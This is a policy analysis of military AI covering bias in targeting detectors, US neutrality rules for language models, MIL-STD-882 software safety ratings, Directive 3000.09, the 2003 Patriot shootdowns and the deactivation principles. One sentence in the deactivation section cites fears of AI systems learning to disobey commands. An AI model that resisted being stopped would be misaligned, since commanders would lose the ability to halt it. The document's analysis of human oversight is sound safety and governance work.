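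Bias can enter at each stage of building and using a system, beginning with the training images. Developers train a model to make few errors on average, so a rare group has little influence on the result. If 200 of 10,000 training images of people show wheelchair users, a model that misses all 200 can still be 98% accurate. SIPRI uses wheelchair users as an example of people a system may fail to detect. Too many images of one group can also cause harm. If news coverage contains more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than white ones, a model trained on those pictures may flag black people as threats more often.

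People then label the images. If they mark groups of young men carrying weapons as hostile, the model learns to flag such groups even in places where they are out hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because testers often compare the model's answers with labels that the same people wrote under the same instructions, so the model can score very well by repeating their error.

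Bias can also come from the choice of proxies, which are measurable signs that stand in for something a sensor can't observe. No camera can record hostility or civilian status, so designers use signs such as movement, clothing or phone use. A system might treat a prepaid phone as evidence that someone is a fighter, though in some communities most civilians use them. A system that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity will undercount people who have no phone. The same problem arises when designers use a building's shape, layout or materials to identify a command post. SIPRI's experts thought the risk was highest where a building's status depends on how people use it, because a system might mistake a local religious gathering for military activity.

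One workshop case was a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its designers had trained it to hold fire when a person raised both arms above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so developers have few examples to train on. The participants broadly agreed that using such a weapon against people would be unlawful unless it could recognise local ways of surrendering.

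Operators add bias through their own choices. A detector typically gives each object a score, and the operator chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. If civilian vehicles in one district differ from those in the model's training data and score higher, the same setting produces more false alarms there. Some systems also adapt to the suggestions a user accepts, and so come to reflect that user's preferences. A system may also become biased as the war goes on, even if the operator changes nothing. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. A model that uses pre-war data will then be wrong about who is present.

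SIPRI divides the resulting harms into two types. In misidentification, the system labels a protected person or object as a target. In failure to identify, it overlooks civilians, so a commander underestimates the harm an attack will do. A decision support system causes harm only if somebody acts on its output, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack at once. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), a post by two SIPRI researchers on the Red Cross's legal blog, argues that such harms are likely to be subtler than policy debates suggest.

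The most direct remedy is to train on data from the place where the force will use the system, but collecting detailed data on a local population means watching that population more closely. Developers may also not know where a force will use their system, particularly if they start from a private company's general-purpose model. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but the researchers could not tell how many states take that view.

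Because nobody can remove all bias, most of the experts also wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. A force may still be legally responsible for a bias it did not intend. SIPRI argues that a negligent failure to take reasonable precautions can be enough for a violation, and gives the example of developers who collect data only from Western media.

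### Measuring bias

Suppose officials allow a vehicle detector to raise false alarms on at most 2% of civilian vehicles, and testers run it on 10,000 such vehicles in two regions.

| | Civilian vehicles | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Region B | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Both regions | 10,000 | 1.9% | 190 |

The detector passes with an overall false-alarm rate of 1.9%. Yet a civilian driver in region B is ten times as likely to trigger an alarm as one in region A, and region B has more than half of the false alarms with a tenth of the vehicles. The overall rate doesn't show this disparity because region A has nine times as many vehicles. The same detector would fail if region B's share of traffic rose from 10% to just over 11%.

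The obvious solution is to apply the 2% limit to each region separately, but this takes more testing. At 95% confidence, the method in the previous section requires testing 149 vehicles in each region without a false alarm. If testers sample vehicles in proportion to traffic, they need about 1,490 in total to get 149 from region B. They can reduce this total by sampling more vehicles from region B than its share of traffic would give. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. For example, 10 false alarms among 100 vehicles are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%.

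Testers also have to choose which groups to compare. Regions are easy because testers know where they recorded each vehicle. Comparing error rates by ethnicity or disability is much harder because somebody first has to record those details. The Defense Innovation Board noticed a related tension in personnel work, where hiding demographic details can help an organisation treat similar cases alike, but fair treatment for some protected groups may depend on considering those details.

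A small gap between groups is a poor target by itself. Engineers could close the gap in the example by making the detector worse in region A, until it raised false alarms on 10% of vehicles everywhere, but civilians in region A would then face ten times as many false alarms. Setting a maximum false alarm rate for every group avoids this. To meet it in region B, engineers might raise the score needed for an alarm there, but the detector would then miss more enemy vehicles. Better training data might reduce both kinds of error. Until then, a commander has to trade one against the other, and the instruction to "minimize" unintended bias doesn't specify how many missed enemy vehicles are acceptable.

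A detector can have the same error rates in two regions and still put people at unequal risk. Suppose engineers improve the detector so that in both regions it flags 2% of civilian vehicles and 90% of hostile ones. Region A has 1,000 hostile vehicles and 9,000 civilian ones, so the detector raises 900 correct alarms and 180 false ones, and 83% of its alarms are correct. Region B has 10 hostile vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, so the detector raises 9 correct alarms and 20 false ones, and only 31% are correct. A soldier who learned to trust the alarms in region A and still trusts them in region B will be wrong about two times in three. If hostile vehicles are rarer in one region, a detector that raises false alarms cannot have both the same error rates and equally trustworthy alarms in the two regions.

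Testers therefore have to decide which measure matters for each use. For a system that only directs a camera, the false-alarm rate may be enough. If an alarm can lead to an attack, the share of alarms that are correct is at least as important. Neither the American principle nor the British one specifies a measure.

### Ideological neutrality in language models

The second requirement began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately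 build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

As the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains, the order also requires new contracts to make the supplier responsible for decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the model does not comply. The supplier first gets a reasonable period to correct the problem.

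On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies, including the military departments, to put the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless the director extends it.

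M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence, and command and control. Vought encouraged agencies to follow the memo for these systems where practicable, and referred agencies to other policies, including the defence department's 2022 *Pathway* and Directive 3000.09. Within the department, the memo is therefore binding mainly for models used in office and administrative work.

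Officials must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for a second set of documents. These cover training steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions the model receives with every question, and the content filters. The agency can also ask for the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests. Suppliers may have to disclose any training done outside the United States and any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A company that resells someone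 else's model may have to list its own modifications.

Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing suppliers to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Agencies should also make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". An official can then terminate the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct an identified violation. M-26-04 sets no minimum score for models.

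The defence department soon gave objectivity more weight than M-26-04 required. GAO reports that the Secretary emphasised model objectivity as a "primary procurement criterion" in the January 2026 strategy. The strategy gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government.

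On 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official in charge of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memorandum with three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office requesting the model uses the first to record which transparency requirements apply. The second is text for the solicitation, telling suppliers what documents to submit, and the third is text for the contract itself. Tenaglia described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, but let the department's components adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The Department of Energy (2026) had sent its contracting officers similar instructions in May.

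Harper mentions no passing score in any of the templates. A supplier therefore knows which documents to submit but may not know how neutral its model has to be.

### The dispute over neutrality

The White House argues that ideological biases built into a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the American founders. An intelligence analyst who asks a factual question needs the answer that the evidence supports, whatever the developer's politics. Users also can't easily correct a hidden slant. If thousands of staff use one model, they may all receive the same slant, whereas the biases of thousands of advisers would partly cancel out. Armed forces also have reason not to buy a partisan tool because they serve governments of either party.

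Critics reply that neither officials nor suppliers can say exactly what a neutral model would be. In August 2026 four civil society groups asked the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, to drop the requirements from its draft contract terms. EPIC (2026), one of the four, calls them "ill-defined". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the January strategy, criticises the defence department on the same grounds, describing model objectivity as an undefined criterion that the Secretary has made a primary procurement standard. The Defense Innovation Board went further in 2019. It wrote in a footnote to its discussion of bias that "there is no value-neutrality in any AI system", because people choose the data, the measures and the uses, and it considered a continual emphasis on complete objectivity misleading.

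Critics can also point to the order's wording, which names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma but gives no example from the political right. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". When Vought restated the neutrality principle in M-26-04, he left out the words "such as DEI". The wording agencies must apply is therefore more even-handed than the order's, although the order remains in force.

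Neutrality is difficult to measure even when everyone agrees on the aim. M-26-04 mentions testing pairs of prompts on political topics as one method. For example, testers might ask a model to criticise 200 politicians from one party and 200 from the other. If it refused 24 of the first requests and 8 of the second, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But someone has to judge whether the two groups are comparable. If more politicians in the first group were facing trial, the model's caution might be justified. Two answers can also be equally long and polite while one is false. On a question where the evidence clearly favours one side, a model that supports both sides equally would look neutral but fail the truth-seeking principle.

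The rule on developers raises a further problem because it forbids them to encode ideology *intentionally*. Paired prompts can show that a model's answers are lopsided, but this may result from its training text without anyone having intended it. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the standing instructions and training records, which an agency receives only if it asks for the second set of documents.

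Supporters of the requirement can reasonably reply that testers don't need a perfect definition of neutrality to notice that a model refuses requests about one party three times as often as requests about another. Testers can also check the answers to many factual questions without taking a political position. Supporters can also point out that M-26-04 relies mainly on disclosure, and that a supplier risks termination if it refuses to fix an identified violation, so one bad answer need not end its contract.

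These replies work better for M-26-04 than for the January strategy. Disclosure is useful even if people disagree about neutrality, because buyers with different views can read the same documents. The January strategy, however, makes objectivity a primary procurement criterion, so officials would use it to choose between suppliers. Without a published benchmark, they could decide what counts as objective after seeing the models' answers, and a cautious supplier might remove accurate material that it expects the current administration to dislike. Publishing the test questions, marking rules and results would reduce both risks. But suppliers could then train their models to pass those questions, so testers would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

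### Whether one requirement helps with the other

Meeting the neutrality requirement does almost nothing to make a system like the vehicle detector fairer. The detector expresses no political opinions, and it would be just as unfair to drivers in region B if all its developers were nonpartisan. M-26-04 also does not automatically apply to it, because it is not a language model. Language models can also have unintended bias unrelated to ideology. A model might translate a majority language well and a minority dialect badly, so that analysts mistake a harmless message for a threat, and asking it questions about American politicians would not reveal the problem.

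A system can pass a test for unintended bias without being ideologically neutral. For example, its promotion model could have equal error rates for men and women while its chatbot favours one political party.

Some evidence can serve both purposes, however. A data card may show which regions or languages are scarce in the training data. M-26-04 notes that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks that compare performance across languages, which could reveal the weak translation of the minority dialect. Paired testing is also useful for both requirements. Testers can swap the party in a political question, or the sex of a candidate in a personnel file, and check whether the response changes. An office that buys a language model for personnel work could ask for both tests at little extra cost, but the standard documents on neutrality won't necessarily include the test for sex bias.

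The two requirements could conflict when developers try to correct unintended bias. To stop a model from associating one ethnic group with terrorism, they might add training examples or adjust its answers. The executive order describes DEI as including the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output, and lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to. The MOD, by contrast, names designers' subconscious biases as a common source of discrimination in AI. An American supplier might therefore hesitate to make a correction that a British customer would expect.

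The truth-seeking principle can often justify correcting bias. If a model raises ten times as many false alarms about civilians from one group as about other civilians, it is making factual errors about that group, and correcting them makes it more accurate. A supplier can defend the change on those grounds if it records the error rates before and after. This defence is weaker where there is no correct answer to compare with, such as when a model ranks candidates for promotion and people disagree about what merit means.

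## Human safety: preventing accidental harm to troops and civilians

The American list has no separate principle on human safety. The two principles that bear on it, "Reliable" and "Governable", do not mention troops or civilians. The British MOD requires teams to identify everyone a system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effect on each group. It also distinguishes a weapon's intended harm from its other harmful effects. Its engineers define "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so someone must still decide how much harm is tolerable.

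In the United States, most of the detail comes from MIL-STD-882, the standard safety engineers use for all military equipment, and Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. Both are older than the principles.

### Rating hazards under MIL-STD-882

The current edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from May 2012 and was first amended in September 2023. In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft a Revision F if the reviewing bodies agreed. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *STANDARD PRACTICE SYSTEM SAFETY* (2012), still listed the 2012 edition as the latest in June 2026.

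Engineers start by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintentional death, injury or damage. They rate each hazard's severity, from catastrophic (which includes any death) to negligible, and its probability over the life of the equipment, from frequent to improbable. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is a "high" risk if it is likely to happen at some point in the equipment's life, "serious" if the chance is remote, and still "medium" if it is improbable.

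Engineers then reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference. Ideally, they design the hazard out. If that is impossible, they alter the design to make the hazard less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they are the weakest measures, and an instruction to check every output is a procedure. An official must accept any remaining risk, and if that risk is high, the service's most senior acquisition official must sign for it.

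Software needs separate treatment because its probability of failure is hard to estimate. Engineers know a pump's wear rate from thousands of similar pumps, but most software is written for one application and has no such history. The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Control and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

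| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing and nobody else can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safety mechanism or an operator has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone else must complete the command, or several independent sources inform the decision | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
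| 4. Influential: the software only supplies information, and nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it doesn't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing. If a team doesn't finish the work for index 1, it has to record the software as a high risk. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the senior official to accept the risk.

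These software tables are mandatory for every contractor whose contract cites the standard. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* notes that if a contract names no specific tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. The tables are in Section 4. The more detailed analyses are required only if an official writes them into the contract.

### A worked case: a driverless truck

A driverless supply truck might use a trained model to detect people on foot. If the model misses a soldier, the truck could drive on and kill them, so the severity of this hazard is catastrophic. At normal speed nobody else can brake in time, so the software is in control category 1. The index is therefore 1, and the team has to do all the analysis and testing.

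Engineers might add a laser sensor that is wired directly to the brakes and works without the model. This moves the software to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1, so the software needs just as much analysis. The sensor does, however, greatly reduce the probability of an accident. Guidance in the standard's appendix puts the upper limit for "remote" at one chance in a thousand over the equipment's life. Without the sensor, if the truck meets 20,000 people in its path during that time and every miss kills someone, the model can miss no more than one person in 20 million. By the trial-count method described earlier, testers would need about 60 million encounters without a miss to show this at 95% confidence.

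If the truck also had a laser sensor that fails once in 1,000 encounters, the model could be allowed to miss one person in 20,000. Testing would then take about 60,000 encounters for the model and 3,000 for the sensor. This works only if the two fail independently, and thick dust could blind both. The hazard would still be a "serious" risk because its severity would not change. Fencing off the road would be better than either device, since the truck would no longer encounter anyone on foot.

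### Where learned behaviour strains the method

The severity and control ratings work for a trained model as well as for ordinary software, because they depend on what the system could do to people. The analysis that index 1 requires is harder to do for a trained model. The model's behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training, so a reviewer could check every line of the truck's code without finding out whether the model recognises a soldier in a rain poncho.

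The MOD describes the same problem as a loss of traceability. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement from the whole system to a detailed instruction, then to the code and the test that checks it. With machine learning, this often fails at the detailed level because nobody writes down how the model should do its task. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. This is sensible, but it gives weaker evidence than full traceability, since the training images could include soldiers in every kind of clothing and the model could still have learned to recognise the road they were standing on rather than the soldiers.

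Hazards are also harder to list for a detector than for specified software, where engineers can go through each function and ask what happens if it fails, acts too late or acts at the wrong moment. A detector has one very large function, and nobody can list all the images that would make it fail. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an engineering paper, notes that MIL-STD-882E does little to define which safety measures suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

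A team that can't complete the analysis for index 1 may still record a high risk and ask a senior official to accept it, which at least identifies who made the decision. JSP 936 adds a firmer limit by forbidding MOD staff to adopt AI in the applications where uncertainty about the evidence itself is too great.

### Britain: risk ratings, safety cases and named officers

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks stay within the relevant branch of the ministry. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's top two civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Even a low-cost project can therefore need a minister's approval because of the harm it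 might cause. AI that contributes to physical attacks also gets special attention.

The MOD bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This makes sense for a well-tested brake but is more questionable when the safeguard is a person who is supposed to check the model's output. The team can lower the rating, and with it the seniority of the approver, by assuming that the person will check reliably.

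If a system could hurt people, its safety case also has to cover the hazards that AI introduces. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The truck's safety case might claim that it will not hit people on foot. Narrower claims about the model, the laser sensor and the speed limit would support that claim, each with its own test results. This approach suits learned behaviour better than a fixed list of analyses, because a team can choose whatever evidence bears on the claim. But it also lets a team start from the conclusion and collect evidence to match.

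In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. People assessing a trained model with a good record in exercises could make the same assumption.

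The MOD also wants a named person to be responsible for each part of the argument. Leaders of medium- and high-risk projects must inform their branch's senior officer for responsible AI. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Teams must state where humans are involved and who is accountable for every agreed context of use. The directive recommends an ethics manager and an independent check for larger or riskier projects.

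### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is more specific about weapons than either list of principles. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

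The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgement need not involve manual control of the weapon, and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A person therefore does not have to approve each shot, and American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a weapon to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships, knowing what else is there and how the weapon behaves, may have exercised enough judgement before the weapon chooses a target.

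Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself, and it sets out how such a weapon can get approval.

Other countries use different words. The British MOD bases its policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives NATO's wording as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also reports that Australia did not join 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise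 "judgment" once, before launch. But since the British version also depends on context, the practical difference may be small.

The directive also requires minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The original 2012 version, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists causes of failure that include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, software errors and enemy cyber attacks, so a weapon can fail in this sense even if every component works. The directive also has clauses on ending an engagement, which concern deactivation.

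Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second. Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
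- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects
- similar defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to meet the rules on design and testing. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is in practice. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

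The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in 2023, adding the AI principles, a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. Kahn reached a similar view in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants international law on autonomous weapons, objected to this continuity and called the directive "an inadequate response" to the risks.

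### The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over definitions

The President's 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the pace and, in a letter to the Secretary, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, in the hope that an allied government would then restrict American bases or overflights. Ordinary safety analysis can miss this danger. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text could adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons anyway.

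Most of the argument is about which systems the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software that directs many drones may soon choose the targets. It calls for the definition to include any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Otherwise each drone might be classed as semi-autonomous because it attacks only the targets it is given, while no one reviews the software that chooses them.

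Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, points to a different gap. Some weapons that can act autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous. An operator chooses the targets today, but the hardware and much of the software needed to choose them without an operator may already be installed. A definition based on a force's stated use of a weapon can then become wrong after a change of settings.

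The CSIS proposal would close one gap, but the definition of an autonomous weapon would still exclude software that recommends a target for a person to approve. Such software does not engage "without further intervention", however quickly the person clicks. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain what those would be. In both cases safety depends heavily on the person who approves the attack, and two wartime failures show what can go wrong at that step.

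### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 its software, which contained no trained model, already did much of the work that defence departments now want to give to AI. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

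The MOD's board of inquiry (2004) found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the crew's training had focused on reacting to generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's full communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

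On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had by then become more cautious and kept launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

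A Defense Science Board task force (2005) concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust its software, and that they needed more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put more of the blame on the Army, which he argued had automated the system without training crews to supervise it. He also argued that people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then questioning it within seconds.

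These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Better transponders or narrower criteria would have reduced false alarms, while better training would have helped operators recognise the remaining ones. A human operator made the decision to fire, which nominally safeguarded the Tornado's crew and put the software in a lower MIL-STD-882 control category than full autonomy. But almost all of the operator's information came from the software, so the software effectively determined the decision.

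Patriot also shows the limits of the current exemptions from senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend against sudden attacks by targeting objects rather than people, and Patriot fits that description. The Tornado's crew died because the software mistook their aircraft for an uncrewed target.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. One American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 120 children. According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. American forces had used AI to help identify targets, and struck about 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

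*Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a model recommended the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to check it.

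Palantir's statement could be true without settling the matter, because if a database listed the building as military, software that correctly passed on the entry worked as intended. The mistake could also have happened without any AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved there years before. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead.

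The main difference is pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had probably prepared many of them before the war and several people could work at once. Still, a force that uses AI to produce targets faster must also check them faster or employ more people to check them, or each target will get less attention.

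### What a human approver can catch

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (reported by Oliverio in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Besides time, an approver needs evidence that could show the recommendation to be wrong.

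Suppose a targeting system makes 100 wrong recommendations. In 50 cases a fresh image would reveal the mistake, and in the other 50 the error is in a database that both the system and the approver rely on. An approver who catches 90% of the first group and none of the second will stop 45 wrong attacks and allow 55. An extra hour with the same database would not help the approver catch the second group. Someone would have to take a new photograph, ask a person who knows the town, or check when an analyst last confirmed the entry.

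Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements, but more time helps only if the people deciding learn something new in it. An extra minute might have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft's path would have given the firing crew new evidence. In Minab, it would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer information. A fixed minimum would also be hard to apply to missile defence, because the missile may hit before the time is up.

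The MOD's directive recommends that when AI advises an operator, teams should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from, and an expert should make additional checks on risky decisions. It also recommends training to help users judge when to trust a system. None of these measures is mandatory, so a team under pressure could skip them.

Human approvers are still worth having, even if they stop only 45 of every 100 wrong attacks. The system that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. But it is a mistake to count approval as a safeguard without measuring how often it works. A force could add false targets to exercises without telling the approvers, much as airport security staff are shown fake images of weapons in luggage, and record how many they reject at a realistic pace. Safety engineers could then use a measured failure rate instead of an assumed one.

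### The American civilian harm programme since 2025

Before 2025 the United States was building an organisation to look for such mistakes. In August 2022 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin approved the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, after press investigations of earlier air strikes, including one that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The plan, which covered more than AI, placed specialists in military commands and called for "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets, so that planners would not see only what they expected. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to collect lessons and train staff. Instruction 3000.17 made the approach standing policy in December 2023.

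In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the new leadership was moving to close both the Center and the Pentagon office that ran the policy. Congress had written the Center into law in December 2022, so the Secretary cannot abolish it by memorandum, but the law does little to guarantee its staff or influence. The red teams and specialists exist under departmental policy, which the Secretary can change. Public documents do not show how many of them were still working when the war with Iran began, or whether any reviewed the target in Minab.

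## Deactivation: stopping a system temporarily or for good

If testing and human approval both miss a fault, the last protection is to stop the system. The United States and NATO each cover this in one sentence of their principles. Engineers and commanders have to work out who stops the system, how quickly, and whether anyone can start it again.

### The "governable" principle

In its 2019 draft, the Defense Innovation Board asked for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The version adopted in the US Department of Defense's *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) keeps disengagement and deactivation but drops "human or automated" and "escalatory".

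Dropping "human or automated" had a limited effect, because the draft already let engineers choose either one. But the phrase did remind them that a stop can be triggered by a person or automatically. The adopted sentence lets a team give a system only a manual switch, even if its faults would do their damage in under a second, or only an automatic cut-off that no operator can trigger.

The word "escalatory" reflected the Board's worry that AI systems on opposing sides might set each other off, much as trading programs have done in stock market "flash crashes". The phrase "unintended behavior" probably covers this, although each system may be doing what its designers intended. Neither version clearly covers a commander who needs to stop a system that is working properly, for example because a ceasefire has begun.

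In a footnote, the Board explained why it did not demand that every AI system have a complete off switch. It said the department already has weapons without AI that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. The Board added that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable", and offered its wording as a compromise. The comparison with older weapons is fair for a missile that flies to a point its crew chose, but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because it may make many choices once no one can call it back.

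NATO's 2021 principle is looser than the American one about stopping a system. NATO members promise "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour. Disengagement and deactivation are only examples, so confining a system to a smaller area might also be enough. The sentence is also broader than the American one, because it covers how forces use AI as well as how engineers design it. NATO has since confirmed that the principle applies to autonomous systems that contain AI.

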